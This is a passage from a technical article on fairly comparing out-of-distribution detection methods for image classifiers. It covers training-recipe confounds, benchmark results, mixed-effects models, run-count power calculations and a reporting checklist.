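Training differs more on ImageNet-1K, where the developers of each official checkpoint used their own recipe. The 30 additional epochs use a learning rate of 0.001, which may be too low to change the features much.

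The results on the smaller datasets seem easy to reproduce. In the supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models* (2025), a rerun of what appears to be the maximum logit scored 87.54% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, compared with 87.52% in OpenOOD v1.5. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 81.16% and 81.05%. The ImageNet findings are less reassuring. The main paper, *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025), links poor detection by torchvision's networks to their pretraining, and its proposed fix improves detection on several of them without retraining.

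The public leaderboards don't remove these differences. OpenOOD has six, divided by dataset and by standard or full-spectrum testing, but not by backbone, training length or type of augmentation. Its evaluation software scores whatever network the user loads. An entry can therefore rank higher because its network was better trained, and readers have to look up how each network was trained to find out.

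### Which methods still lead on CIFAR-10

The table gives near-OOD results on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Type | AUROC (%) | Lead over MSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Post-hoc | 88.03 ± 0.25 | |
| Energy | Post-hoc | 87.58 ± 0.46 | −0.45 |
| KNN | Post-hoc | 90.64 ± 0.20 | +2.61 |
| ARPL | Training-time | 87.44 ± 0.15 | −0.59 |
| VOS | Training-time | 87.70 ± 0.48 | −0.33 |
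| LogitNorm | Training-time | 92.33 ± 0.08 | +4.30 |
| RotPred | Training-time | 92.68 ± 0.27 | +4.65 |

LogitNorm divides the logits f by their length before the softmax, in both training and testing. For any positive number c,

cf / ‖cf‖ = f / ‖f‖

so the network can't lower its loss just by making the logits larger, as it can in ordinary cross-entropy training. The method also discards the length information that helps the maximum logit, yet it detects unfamiliar images much better here. Good detection on CIFAR-10 evidently doesn't depend on that information.

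RotPred adds a second output to the classifier, which learns to predict the angle of rotated images. Its detection score combines both outputs.

These two leads are far too large to come from variation between runs. With three runs each, the standard error of LogitNorm's lead over MSP is about √((0.08² + 0.25²)/3), or 0.15 points, and that of RotPred's lead is 0.21 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, but each lead is more than 20 times its standard error.

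The size of the gain still depends on the baseline. KNN works on the ordinary network and achieves more than half of the gain over MSP that either LogitNorm or RotPred does. LogitNorm beats KNN by 1.7 points and RotPred beats it by 2.0, so a team that already has a trained classifier would gain much less from retraining than the comparison with MSP suggests.

VOS trains on synthetic outliers and uses an energy-type score, so it should be compared with energy. Its near-OOD lead over energy is 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. In published results on other CIFAR-10 tests, it was about two points ahead. One gain persists on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where VOS scores 81.3% and energy scores 79.8%.

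ARPL's result is harder to interpret because its classifier was also less accurate, at 70.7% on CIFAR-100 compared with 77.3% for ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues trained ARPL+CS on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, it reached 78.9%, slightly above their cross-entropy network. With the maximum logit as the score, it also led that network by 2.7 AUROC points on six OOD sets. A common schedule can favour the methods that learn fastest, and ARPL may need more than OpenOOD's default 100 epochs, though the two experiments also differ in test sets and version of the method.

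### What happens on harder datasets

RotPred's near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 is 76.43%, 3.8 points below MSP. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't carry over to a dataset with images of the same size and ten times as many classes.

On ImageNet, post-hoc methods generally do best. ImageNet-200 is the fairer of the two tests in the table below because Zhang and colleagues ran each method on it three times.

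| AUROC (%) | ImageNet-200, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ReAct | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ARPL | 89.23 | 76.30 | 85.50 |
| LogitNorm | 93.04 | 74.62 | 91.54 |
| RotPred | 92.56 | 76.52 | 90.00 |

LogitNorm and RotPred still beat MSP on far-OOD data, by 2.4 to 6.3 points, but ASH, which needs no retraining, gains more. But on ImageNet-200, NPOS, which creates artificial outliers with a nearest-neighbour method, scores 94.49% on far-OOD data, 0.6 points above ASH.

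Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training-time methods may need larger networks or longer training on these datasets. The short fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K could also explain why some methods score so close to MSP. ARPL, for example, is less than 0.3 points away on both tests. These methods don't lead under the benchmark's conditions, but that is weaker evidence against them than a failure after full training would be.

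Many post-hoc gains also disappear when every detector is applied to the same network. Of the 19 alternatives to MSP, only four beat it on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet-200, only temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to calibrate the probabilities, beats MSP on near-OOD data, by 0.35 points. Energy beats MSP by 0.5 to 4.2 points on far-OOD data for all four benchmarks, but on near-OOD data only for CIFAR-100.

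ASH shows how much a detector's value can depend on the dataset. It leads MSP by 2.2 points on ImageNet-1K near-OOD data but trails it by 12.8 on CIFAR-10. The backbones also differ, so the number of classes and image size may not be the only causes.

### Whether RotPred gains from extra computation

Rotation methods usually show the network each image upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If RotPred trains on all four copies, 100 epochs take four times as much computation as 100 epochs of ordinary training.

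Zhang and colleagues measured how long each method takes to score 200 ImageNet images. They name RotPred among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer than a standard forward pass. They don't report training times, and their comparison includes no baseline trained with the same amount of computation as RotPred.

Extra computation probably doesn't fully explain RotPred's gains, because RotPred falls below MSP on CIFAR-100 despite having the same extra rotated copies. The copies also act as augmentation, and the rotation output gives the detector a second source of evidence. Training a plain network for 400 epochs would test the effect of extra computation. Training on rotated images without predicting their angles would help test the effect of augmentation.

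### Outlier Exposure as a gain from data

Outlier Exposure has the highest near-OOD scores on the three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tested it, but it trains on additional outlier images. For CIFAR, they took these images from the 800 ImageNet classes outside TinyImageNet, after removing 203 classes related to CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 ImageNet classes.

| Benchmark | Near-OOD: MSP, Outlier Exposure (%) | Change | Far-OOD: MSP, Outlier Exposure (%) | Change |
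|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03, 94.82 | +6.79 | 90.73, 96.00 | +5.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27, 88.30 | +8.03 | 77.76, 81.41 | +3.65 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34, 84.84 | +1.50 | 90.13, 89.02 | −1.11 |

The outliers share no classes with the test images, but the two can still look alike. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large CIFAR-100 gain to the outliers' similarity to TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

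Wang and colleagues tested the role of similarity by training CIFAR-10 networks with different outliers, either 300,000 random images or YFCC15M, a collection of Flickr photographs. The scores below use the maximum logit.

| Average AUROC (%) | No outliers | 300,000 random images | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six OOD datasets | 94.38 | 98.58 | 97.55 |
| Four open-set tests | 90.32 | 93.63 | 88.63 |

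In the open-set tests, where unseen classes look much like the known ones, changing the outliers turned a gain of 3.3 points into a loss of 1.7. On the six OOD datasets, YFCC15M still gave about three-quarters of the improvement, so close similarity seems to matter less there.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far each test set was from the outliers by averaging the distances in feature space between each OOD image and its K nearest outliers. Detection was worse on test sets farther from the outliers. The correlation alone could reflect other differences between the test sets, but the experiment with changed outliers supports the same explanation.

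Finding suitable outliers is harder when the known classes are already diverse. On ImageNet, training with scene photographs from Places as outliers raised AUROC by 2.1 points for easy unseen classes and 0.5 for hard ones, while YFCC15M lowered it by 0.9 and 2.5 points. On birds, cars and aircraft, detection was worse with either collection than with ordinary training. Over all eight tests, the average AUROC was 84.1% without outliers, 81.0% with Places and 74.2% with YFCC15M. These averages are calculated from the individual scores because the printed averages for Places and YFCC15M, 80.8% and 71.1%, don't match those scores.

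Training with outliers doesn't guarantee a gain, even on the smaller datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained three other methods with the same outlier images as Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD data, MixOE scored 80.95%, UDG 78.02% and MCD 77.07%, compared with 88.30% for Outlier Exposure and 80.27% for MSP without outliers. The training loss therefore matters too, although each method's settings may have contributed to these differences.

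*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) gives a smaller example, using a ResNet-18 that identifies apple-leaf diseases. The OOD images show cars, textures and flowers. Replacing softmax with the energy score raised average AUROC only from 55.7% to 56.6%. Fine-tuning with an energy loss and 1,600 outlier images raised it to 94.4%.

Only part of that gain can be credited to the outliers. Shah also trained a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease, and it reached 79.6% without any outliers. This change to the loss improved the result by 24 points, compared with 39 for the fine-tuned network, which had also trained for longer than the baseline.

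### How the code changes GRAM's rank

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues report that GRAM scores 61.7% on near-OOD data and 79.7% on far-OOD data with the ImageNet ResNet-50, ranking 16th of 19 post-hoc methods on both. But in the 56-recipe study, Krumpl and colleagues found it near the top across their networks.

They used Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' modified version of the OpenOOD software because its GRAM code follows the method's official implementation. The range of training recipes can't explain the difference in results, since GRAM scored even higher on the original ResNet-50, averaging about 91%, than on the other networks. That ResNet-50's accuracy is 76.19%, almost identical to the 76.18% that Zhang and colleagues report, so both studies almost certainly used the same weights.

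Krumpl and colleagues included two easier categories of OOD images, but these can't account for the gap either. Suppose GRAM had kept its OpenOOD scores on near-OOD and far-OOD data and had been perfect on the other two categories. Its average would be

(61.7 + 79.7 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 85.4%

That is still about six points too low. The implementation is the most likely cause, and its effect is probably much larger than six points, because the calculation assumes perfect scores on half the categories.

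Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found GRAM strong in their study of label noise, but they used their own version of the same software, so the two favourable results are not independent checks on the code. Shared software makes comparisons easier to repeat, but any mistake in how it implements a method carries over from one study to the next.

### Rankings that change with the dataset pair

Standardised training doesn't produce a stable ranking of detection methods across datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used one procedure to train ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They paired these datasets with seven OOD datasets and excluded pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16 pairs. They used no OOD images for tuning in the main comparison.

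They repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training data. The table shows how many of the 16 pairs the first method won. POD, their own method, averages the squared distances between a new image's features and those of sample images from each class, then takes the smallest average.

| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
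| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beats Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No method won every comparison in either column, and Mahalanobis went from usually beating ODIN to usually losing to it. The same reversal occurred when both methods could tune on OOD images, with Mahalanobis winning 11 of the 16 pairs with all the data and six with a tenth of it. These counts ignore the size of each win, and the 16 pairs aren't independent tests because they share just three training sets.

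Tajwar and colleagues blame the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. POD's improvement fits this explanation because POD doesn't use a covariance matrix. But training on less data also changes the network. Training the network on a tenth of the images and then fitting the Mahalanobis detector on all of them would separate the two effects.

Two artificial datasets show why the choice of OOD data can reverse the ranking of two detectors even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Both datasets contain two-dimensional points from two classes. One detector uses the softmax confidence of a linear classifier, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point.

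In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from its boundary, so it gives every OOD point higher confidence than any in-distribution point. Softmax gets an AUROC of 0%, while the distance detector gets 100%.

In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where softmax confidence is low, so softmax gets 100%. The distance detector gets only 32.5% because a few stray training points lie near the OOD points, and it therefore scores the OOD points as in-distribution.

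Whole benchmarks conflict similarly on real data. Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs in this experiment, but in OpenOOD v1.5 it loses to MSP on near-OOD and far-OOD data for all four datasets, by up to 21.6 points. Both studies standardised their training, but they used different backbones and mostly different test sets. Tajwar and colleagues' version of the detector also alters each image slightly before measuring its distance, so the implementation may again explain part of the conflict.

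## How to separate the method from the training

Benchmarks with a common protocol usually test each method under a single training recipe, so they don't show whether a gain would hold for a team that trains its networks differently. To find out, researchers have to vary the method and the training separately, and train enough networks to distinguish a real gain from random variation between runs.

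### Run post-hoc detectors on the same set of networks

A fair comparison of post-hoc detectors has four steps:

1. Collect checkpoints that cover several recipes and at least two backbones, with several seeds per recipe where possible. All of them should classify the same classes, and none should have seen the OOD classes during pretraining.
2. Run every detector on every checkpoint, including simple ones such as MSP and the maximum logit.
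3. Tune each detector's settings separately for each checkpoint, using validation images whose OOD classes don't appear in the test sets.
4. On each checkpoint, subtract the baseline's AUROC from the new detector's. Report these differences recipe by recipe before averaging them.

Krumpl and colleagues want this kind of multi-model testing to become standard, because a detector that suits only one network can score well on a benchmark that uses only that network.

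In a small experiment of this type, Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each of six augmentation strategies and applied the same detectors to each network. The table shows AUROC with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Augmentation | MSP (%) | Energy (%) | Energy's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.25 | 80.10 | +0.85 |
| Affine distortions | 90.49 | 91.97 | +1.48 |
| Blanked-out patches | 85.59 | 87.74 | +2.15 |
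| Colour changes | 83.93 | 83.98 | +0.05 |
| Cropping and padding | 90.98 | 93.45 | +2.47 |
| MixUp | 88.62 | 29.08 | −59.54 |

Energy looks like a small, safe improvement on the first five networks, but it does far worse than chance on the MixUp network. Neither the average over all six (a loss of 8.8 points) nor the median (a gain of 1.2) describes the results well. Each row is a single training run, so the size of the MixUp collapse may be partly bad luck. Wang and colleagues also saw MixUp damage the energy score, but by only 11 points.

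Tuning on each checkpoint gives adjustable detectors extra data, including OOD images. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues supply 5,000 familiar validation images and 1,763 OOD ones, and their software keeps whichever setting gives the best AUROC on them. The OOD images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. MSP has nothing to tune, so it can't use these images. A second set of results, with each detector's default settings on every network, is therefore worth reporting.

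### Retrain both methods under both recipes

A training-time method needs at least four kinds of network.

| | Baseline's recipe | New method's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A | B |
| New method | C | D |

Papers often report D − A, which combines two effects:

D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

B − A is the effect of the new recipe on the baseline, and D − B is the effect of the method under that recipe. C − A shows whether the method also helps under the older recipe. On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS appeared to lead by 8.6 points, but filling in these cells showed a tie.

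The recipe should include everything the baseline could also use, such as training length, augmentation, batch size, weight decay and starting weights. The learning rate is an exception because a new loss can change the size of the gradients, so a rate that works well for cross-entropy may work poorly for the new loss. Researchers should tune the rate separately in each cell if they have enough compute.

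Many training-time methods come with their own detection score. To separate the effect of the training from that of the score, researchers can apply the same post-hoc scores to all four kinds of network, which requires no further training. If the new network still leads when scored with MSP or KNN, the training has helped. If it leads only with the new score, researchers can then try that score on the baseline network, provided it works there.

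Methods that fine-tune an existing network need one more control, which is the same network fine-tuned for the same number of steps with the ordinary loss.

### What to hold equal

Two training runs can be equal in one respect and very unequal in another.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What can still differ | When it is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Which method gains more from the same number of passes through the data? | Computation per pass | One method learns slowly, or processes extra copies of each image |
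| Computation | Which method makes better use of a fixed budget? | Number of passes, efficiency of the code | The code for one method is slow, or the budget is too small for it |
| Tuning trials | Which method is better after the same search effort? | Number of settings, width of the search ranges | One method has many more settings, or the ranges suit one method |
| ID accuracy | Does the method help beyond improving classification? | Whatever changes made the accuracies equal | The method works partly by improving accuracy |

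When a method takes more computation per epoch, the best main comparison is usually to give the baseline the same total computation. But if 100 epochs of RotPred take as much computation as 400 ordinary ones, training the baseline for all 400 isn't quite fair, because longer training sometimes makes detection worse, as it did for PixMix. The baseline should be trained for whichever length, up to 400 epochs, works best on validation images.

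With a cosine schedule, each training length needs its own run. After 100 epochs of a 400-epoch run, the learning rate is still at 85% of its starting value, so that checkpoint is not equivalent to a finished 100-epoch network. Testing 100, 200 and 400 epochs therefore takes 700 epochs of training. These runs give a curve of AUROC against computation for each method, and a gain that holds along the whole curve is much more convincing than a gain at one point.

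Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is easy to check but only roughly fair. With 20 random trials, the chance that at least one lands in the best 10% of the search space is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, however many settings a method has. But with six settings instead of one, the best 10% may include combinations that perform well below the optimum. The baseline may also start with an advantage, because researchers have been refining the usual settings for cross-entropy training for years.

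Matching on accuracy can remove part of a method's real benefit, for the reasons given earlier, so it belongs in a secondary analysis.

### Equal tuning in two neighbouring fields

Two other areas of image recognition have already run large comparisons of this kind. In both, most of the apparent progress disappeared.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for tasks such as image search. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. Some of those papers had also changed the backbone. Before any metric learning, a pretrained ResNet-50 found a correct nearest neighbour for 48.7% of bird images, compared with 41.1% for the older GoogLeNet. One paper didn't mention that its code froze the normalisation layers during training,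 which its developers credited with a two-point gain on the bird images. Many papers had also copied weak baseline scores from earlier work, much as open-set researchers did with the 57.7%.

Musgrave and colleagues retrained 14 methods with the same backbone, batch size and augmentation. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to choose the next one, and ran the best settings ten times. Accuracy was nearly flat when plotted against the methods' year of publication.

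"Nearly flat" fairly describes the bird results, where the 2006 contrastive loss found a correct nearest neighbour 59.7% of the time and the best newer method 60.2%. On car images, the contrastive loss scored 69.8% and the best newer method 74.7%, with confidence intervals of less than half a point. Careful controls reduced the claimed gains on car images but did not eliminate them.

Domain generalisation trains a classifier on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and tests it on another kind, such as sketches. Unlike in OOD detection, the classes stay the same and the network still has to name them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets. Each algorithm got 20 random trials for every test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times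 with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also show that results can depend heavily on the data used to choose a method's settings. They tested invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, on a set of coloured digits. It scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when they chose the settings using validation images from the training domains. When they used images from the test domain instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%, a lead of 11.7 points for invariant risk minimisation. They conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. The same should apply to OOD detectors, since a few OOD validation images can be used to choose their settings in the same way.

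Neither study tested OOD detection, so they can't say which detectors work. They do show that a field can run this experiment at scale.

### Methods that need their own schedule

Using the same training recipe for every method can also be unfair to the new one. Musgrave and colleagues trained every method with batches of 32 images, and a loss called FastAP was one of the weakest. With batches of 256, it caught up with the rest on the bird images, while other losses hardly changed. FastAP ranks the images within each batch, so a small batch gives it little to learn from.

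Whether a schedule counts as part of the method depends on how it affects the baseline. Large batches can reasonably be considered part of FastAP, because it requires them and competing methods don't benefit from them. If the baseline had gained just as much, the larger batch would have been an improvement to the training recipe. The only way to know is to train the baseline on the new schedule, which is cell B of the grid.

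When each method needs different training, three comparisons are informative:

- Train both methods with the baseline's usual recipe. This shows what happens if a team adds the method and changes nothing else.
- Train both with the new method's recipe. This shows what the method adds to the training its developers recommend.
- Let each method use its best recipe within the same total budget, choosing the recipe on validation images. This is the most useful comparison for a team that is free to change everything.

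A method that fails under the usual training recipe but wins the third comparison is still good, though its developers should say that it needs the special schedule.

Comparisons should also account for extra training data. A paper that proposes a new loss for training on outlier images, for example, should compare it with Outlier Exposure as well as with a network trained without those images.

### A statistical model for the scores

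Once the networks are trained, averaging within the cells of the grid is often enough. Larger studies with several recipes, backbones and test sets need a model that keeps track of which scores come from the same network. One suitable model for post-hoc detectors is

AUROC = μ + M + R + B + T + MR + MB + RB + MT + S + MS + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall average |
| M | A method's average advantage or disadvantage |
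| R, B, T | The average effects of the recipe, the backbone and the test set |
| MR, MB, MT | How a method's advantage changes with the recipe, backbone or test set |
| RB | How the effect of a recipe changes with the backbone |
| S | The luck of one training run (its seed), shared by every detector on that network |
| MS | Luck that affects one detector on one network, shared across test sets |
| ε | Whatever remains |

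This is a mixed-effects model, with both fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a separate estimate for each named option, such as each method. A random effect treats the options as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. Seeds are always random effects, because no particular seed is of interest. Two recipes are too few to estimate how much recipes vary, so recipes should be fixed effects in that case. With ten or more, researchers can treat MR as random and estimate how the method's lead would vary across recipes they didn't test.

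Suppose a method's average lead is 1.5 points and varies between training recipes with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation is roughly normal, the method would help on about 77% of recipes and hurt on the rest. This percentage is more useful than the average alone, although published recipes are not a random sample of the ones teams will use.

The MS term is easy to forget. A detector that happens to suit one network may do well with that network on all eight test sets, and without MS those eight scores would count as independent evidence. With training-time methods, each network belongs to only one method, so S and MS merge into a single term.

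*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) tests a method by fitting a statistical model of the scores twice, with and without a term for the method, and comparing how well the two versions explain the scores. In a rerun of a text-summarisation method, the method scored 44.72 against the baseline's 44.15. The difference had a p-value below 0.0001 but a standardised effect size of only about 0.1. A large test set can make even a tiny gain statistically significant, so the size of the gain should always appear next to the p-value.

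Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019), in *DECoVaC*, used a mixed-effects model to compare sources of variation in few-shot learning, where a network learns new classes from a handful of images. Over 9,000 runs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 4.2 points between hyperparameter settings and 0.6 points between seeds. They drew the settings at random and didn't tune them, so the larger figure is the variation facing someone who picks plausible values without tuning. Running more seeds would do little to make that person's comparison fair.

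The 100% ceiling on AUROC can create interactions, so refitting the model to log(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)) is a useful check. Some detectors also vary much more between seeds than others, so the model should estimate a separate spread for each detector.

### How many recipes are enough

The same approach can estimate how many recipes a reliable ranking needs. Hagmann and colleagues define reliability as the share of variance that comes from real differences between the things being compared. For detectors tested on the same networks, the recipe's main effect cancels out, because it moves every detector equally. The remaining variance comes from the detector effect, the recipe-detector interaction and noise.

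Converting the variance shares from the 56-recipe study into these components gives a reliability of roughly 24% for a ranking based on one recipe. The average rank correlation between recipes in that study gives a higher figure, about 41%, because ranks limit the influence of a few spectacular failures. If R₁ is the reliability with one recipe, averaging over k recipes gives

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

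Reaching 75%, which is good on a scale that Hagmann and colleagues quote, takes ten recipes with the lower figure and five with the higher one. These are rough estimates from one architecture, and a set without adversarially trained networks might need fewer recipes. They still suggest that benchmarking on one ResNet-50 is a weak basis for ranking detectors, and that using ten varied networks would be much better.

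### How many training runs are enough

With n runs per method and a standard deviation of s between runs, the 95% interval on a difference between two averages is

± t × s × √(2/n)

For MSP on CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.25 points over three runs. Suppose a second method varies by the same amount. With three runs each, t is 2.776, so the interval is

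± 2.776 × 0.25 × √(2/3) = ± 0.57 points

A lead of half a point would be inconclusive even for this unusually stable detector. The value of t is large because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. On its own, a standard deviation of 0.25 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.13 to 1.57.

Power is the chance that an experiment detects a gain of a given size. To detect a gain of Δ points with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

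n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The table applies the formula to three of the deviations that Szyc and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set. For very small counts, the correct number is a run or two higher.

| Detector | Standard deviation (points) | Runs to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
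| Maximum logit | 1.51 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 6.29 | 622 | 156 | 25 |
| KNN | 14.89 | 3,481 | 871 | 140 |

Training 280 networks to confirm a five-point gain for KNN isn't worthwhile. KNN was far steadier in OpenOOD v1.5, so fixing the recipe would probably take far less work than averaging over the instability. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, which is doubtful when some runs fall to chance. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that breaking such assumptions can make the error rates of these tests inaccurate.

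An average over a few seeds can be badly misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm, identical except for the seed, split into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.0016. The p-value probably exaggerates the difference, because the test used whole learning curves, whose neighbouring points aren't independent, but five runs were still too few to give a stable average.

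*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a small pilot of about ten paired seeds, enough to estimate the spread of the differences before calculating how many runs the full study needs. It also points out that runs with the same seed can give different results on a graphics processor, where exact repeatability is often impractical.

### Pair the scores where possible

Comparing two post-hoc detectors on the same checkpoints needs far fewer networks, because the luck of each training run largely cancels. The variance of the difference is

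σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' scores. With n shared checkpoints and a standard deviation of s_D between the differences, the requirement falls to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s_D²/Δ² ≈ 7.85 × s_D²/Δ²

Comparing detectors on the same networks makes small differences easier to detect. For example, energy narrowly beat the maximum logit in ten comparisons on the CIFAR-10 ResNets. Because the ten differences are all positive and average only 0.03 points, their standard deviation can't be above about 0.13, even allowing for rounding, whereas each detector's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.42. Detecting a lead of 0.1 points would therefore take 14 networks if both detectors were run on the same ones, but 277 per detector if they were run on different ones. A lead that small doesn't matter in practice, but the same arithmetic applies to larger ones.

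Training-time methods can't share a checkpoint, but they can share seeds, data order and data splits. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend pairing runs this way and say that it does no harm when it doesn't help. But it can do harm in very small experiments. With three runs per method, pairing raises the critical t value for a 95% interval from 2.776 to 4.303, so it narrows the expected interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.6. Two different losses may change training so much that the correlation is much lower. For unpaired runs, their appendix adds the two standard deviations, but the correct standard deviation of the difference is √(σ_A² + σ_B²), which is 29% smaller than the sum when the two are equal.

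Chance affects results through the data split and the tuned settings as well as the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of chance at a time on five tasks, covering images, text and proteins. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and so did using settings from separate tuning searches, which caused about as much variation as the initial weights. They recommend randomising as many of these as possible, since three seeds on one data split with one set of tuned settings will make a result look more certain than it is.

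Tuning again for every run is the ideal, but k runs with T trials each take about k × T trainings. Tuning once and reusing the settings takes about k + T. In their experiments, the full version took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours for the cheap one. The cheap version has a limit, because all its runs share the same lucky or unlucky settings. If σ² is the variance of one run and ρ is now the correlation between runs, the variance of their average is

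σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

If runs that share a tuning search have a correlation of only 0.1, 100 of them give about as much information as nine independent runs. So after a point, a second tuning search is a better use of computation than more seeds.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose counting a new method as an improvement only if it beats the baseline in at least 75% of paired runs, with a confidence interval that excludes 50%. Testing this with 5% error rates takes 29 runs per method. In simulations based on their five tasks, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%.

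Under the 75% rule, a negligible gain in OOD detection can pass if the methods' scores vary little between runs. With unpaired runs and normally distributed scores, the rule corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations, which is 0.24 points for the stable MSP example and 14 points for the erratic KNN. Researchers should therefore also state the smallest gain that would matter in use, ideally before they see any results.

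### What a small crossed experiment costs

Consider a study with two methods, two recipes and two backbones, which makes eight combinations. Let one unit be the cost of a 100-epoch baseline run on the smaller backbone. Suppose that the long recipe takes 300 epochs, the larger backbone doubles the cost and the new method adds 50%. One seed for all eight combinations then costs

(1 + 3) × (1 + 2) × (1 + 1.5) = 30 units

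Tuning can easily cost more than the final runs. The table assumes five seeds and 20 tuning trials per search.

| Design | Final runs | Tuning | Total (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations, each tuned separately | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| All eight, with each method tuned once on the cheapest combination | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Six combinations, with each method tuned once | 75 | 50 | 125 |

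The six-combination design keeps the full two-by-two grid on the smaller backbone and runs both methods on the larger backbone with the short recipe only. It can't show whether method and recipe interact the same way on both backbones, but it is enough to answer the main question. If one unit takes an hour on one graphics processor, the study takes just over five days instead of a month. Settings tuned on the short recipe may not suit the long one, so a few extra learning-rate trials on the long recipe would be worthwhile.

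If the standard deviation across seeds is one point, five seeds per combination give an interval of about ±1.3 points on the method effect under one recipe, and about ±1.8 on the change in that effect between recipes. The second interval is wider because it involves four averages instead of two. Five seeds are enough to detect a nine-point interaction like the one on TinyImageNet, but not to confirm a half-point lead.

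Fractional designs reduce the number of training runs further by leaving out combinations according to a rule. If the factors are the method, longer training, augmentation and label smoothing, each either on or off, a full design has 16 combinations. A fractional design can run only the eight with an even number of factors on: none, the six pairs and all four. Each factor is on in four of these and off in the other four, so every network contributes to the estimate of each factor's effect.

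This smaller design can't separate the interaction between the method and label smoothing from the interaction between longer training and augmentation. The second interaction may well be real, since augmented images often take longer to learn. If the combined estimate is large, researchers can run the other eight combinations to find out which interaction is responsible.

The same trick is a bad idea with only three factors. Running only half of the eight combinations of method, recipe and backbone would mix the interaction between method and recipe with the backbone's main effect, so the study couldn't answer the question it was designed for.

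Szyc and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training is often too expensive for large networks. A reasonable compromise is to run the crossed design on a smaller dataset and then check the two or three most important combinations at full scale. Saving the features and logits from every network lets other researchers test new post-hoc scores without retraining.

### A reporting checklist

- Give the full recipe for every network, including the baseline: epochs, schedule, batch size, augmentation, label smoothing, weight decay and starting weights.
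- Name the exact backbone implementation and any pretraining data, and say whether that data contains the OOD test classes.
- Report the baseline under the new method's recipe, and the new method under the baseline's.
- Report training time and the number of tuning trials for each method.
- Say which images chose the settings and the final checkpoint.
- Give the number of runs, the standard deviation and a confidence interval on the difference itself.
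- Compare post-hoc detectors on shared checkpoints, and show the difference for each recipe as well as the average.
- Mark every score copied from another paper, and describe how its network was trained.
- State the smallest gain that would matter, and whether the experiment had enough runs to detect it.
- Publish the code, the checkpoints and the results of failed runs.
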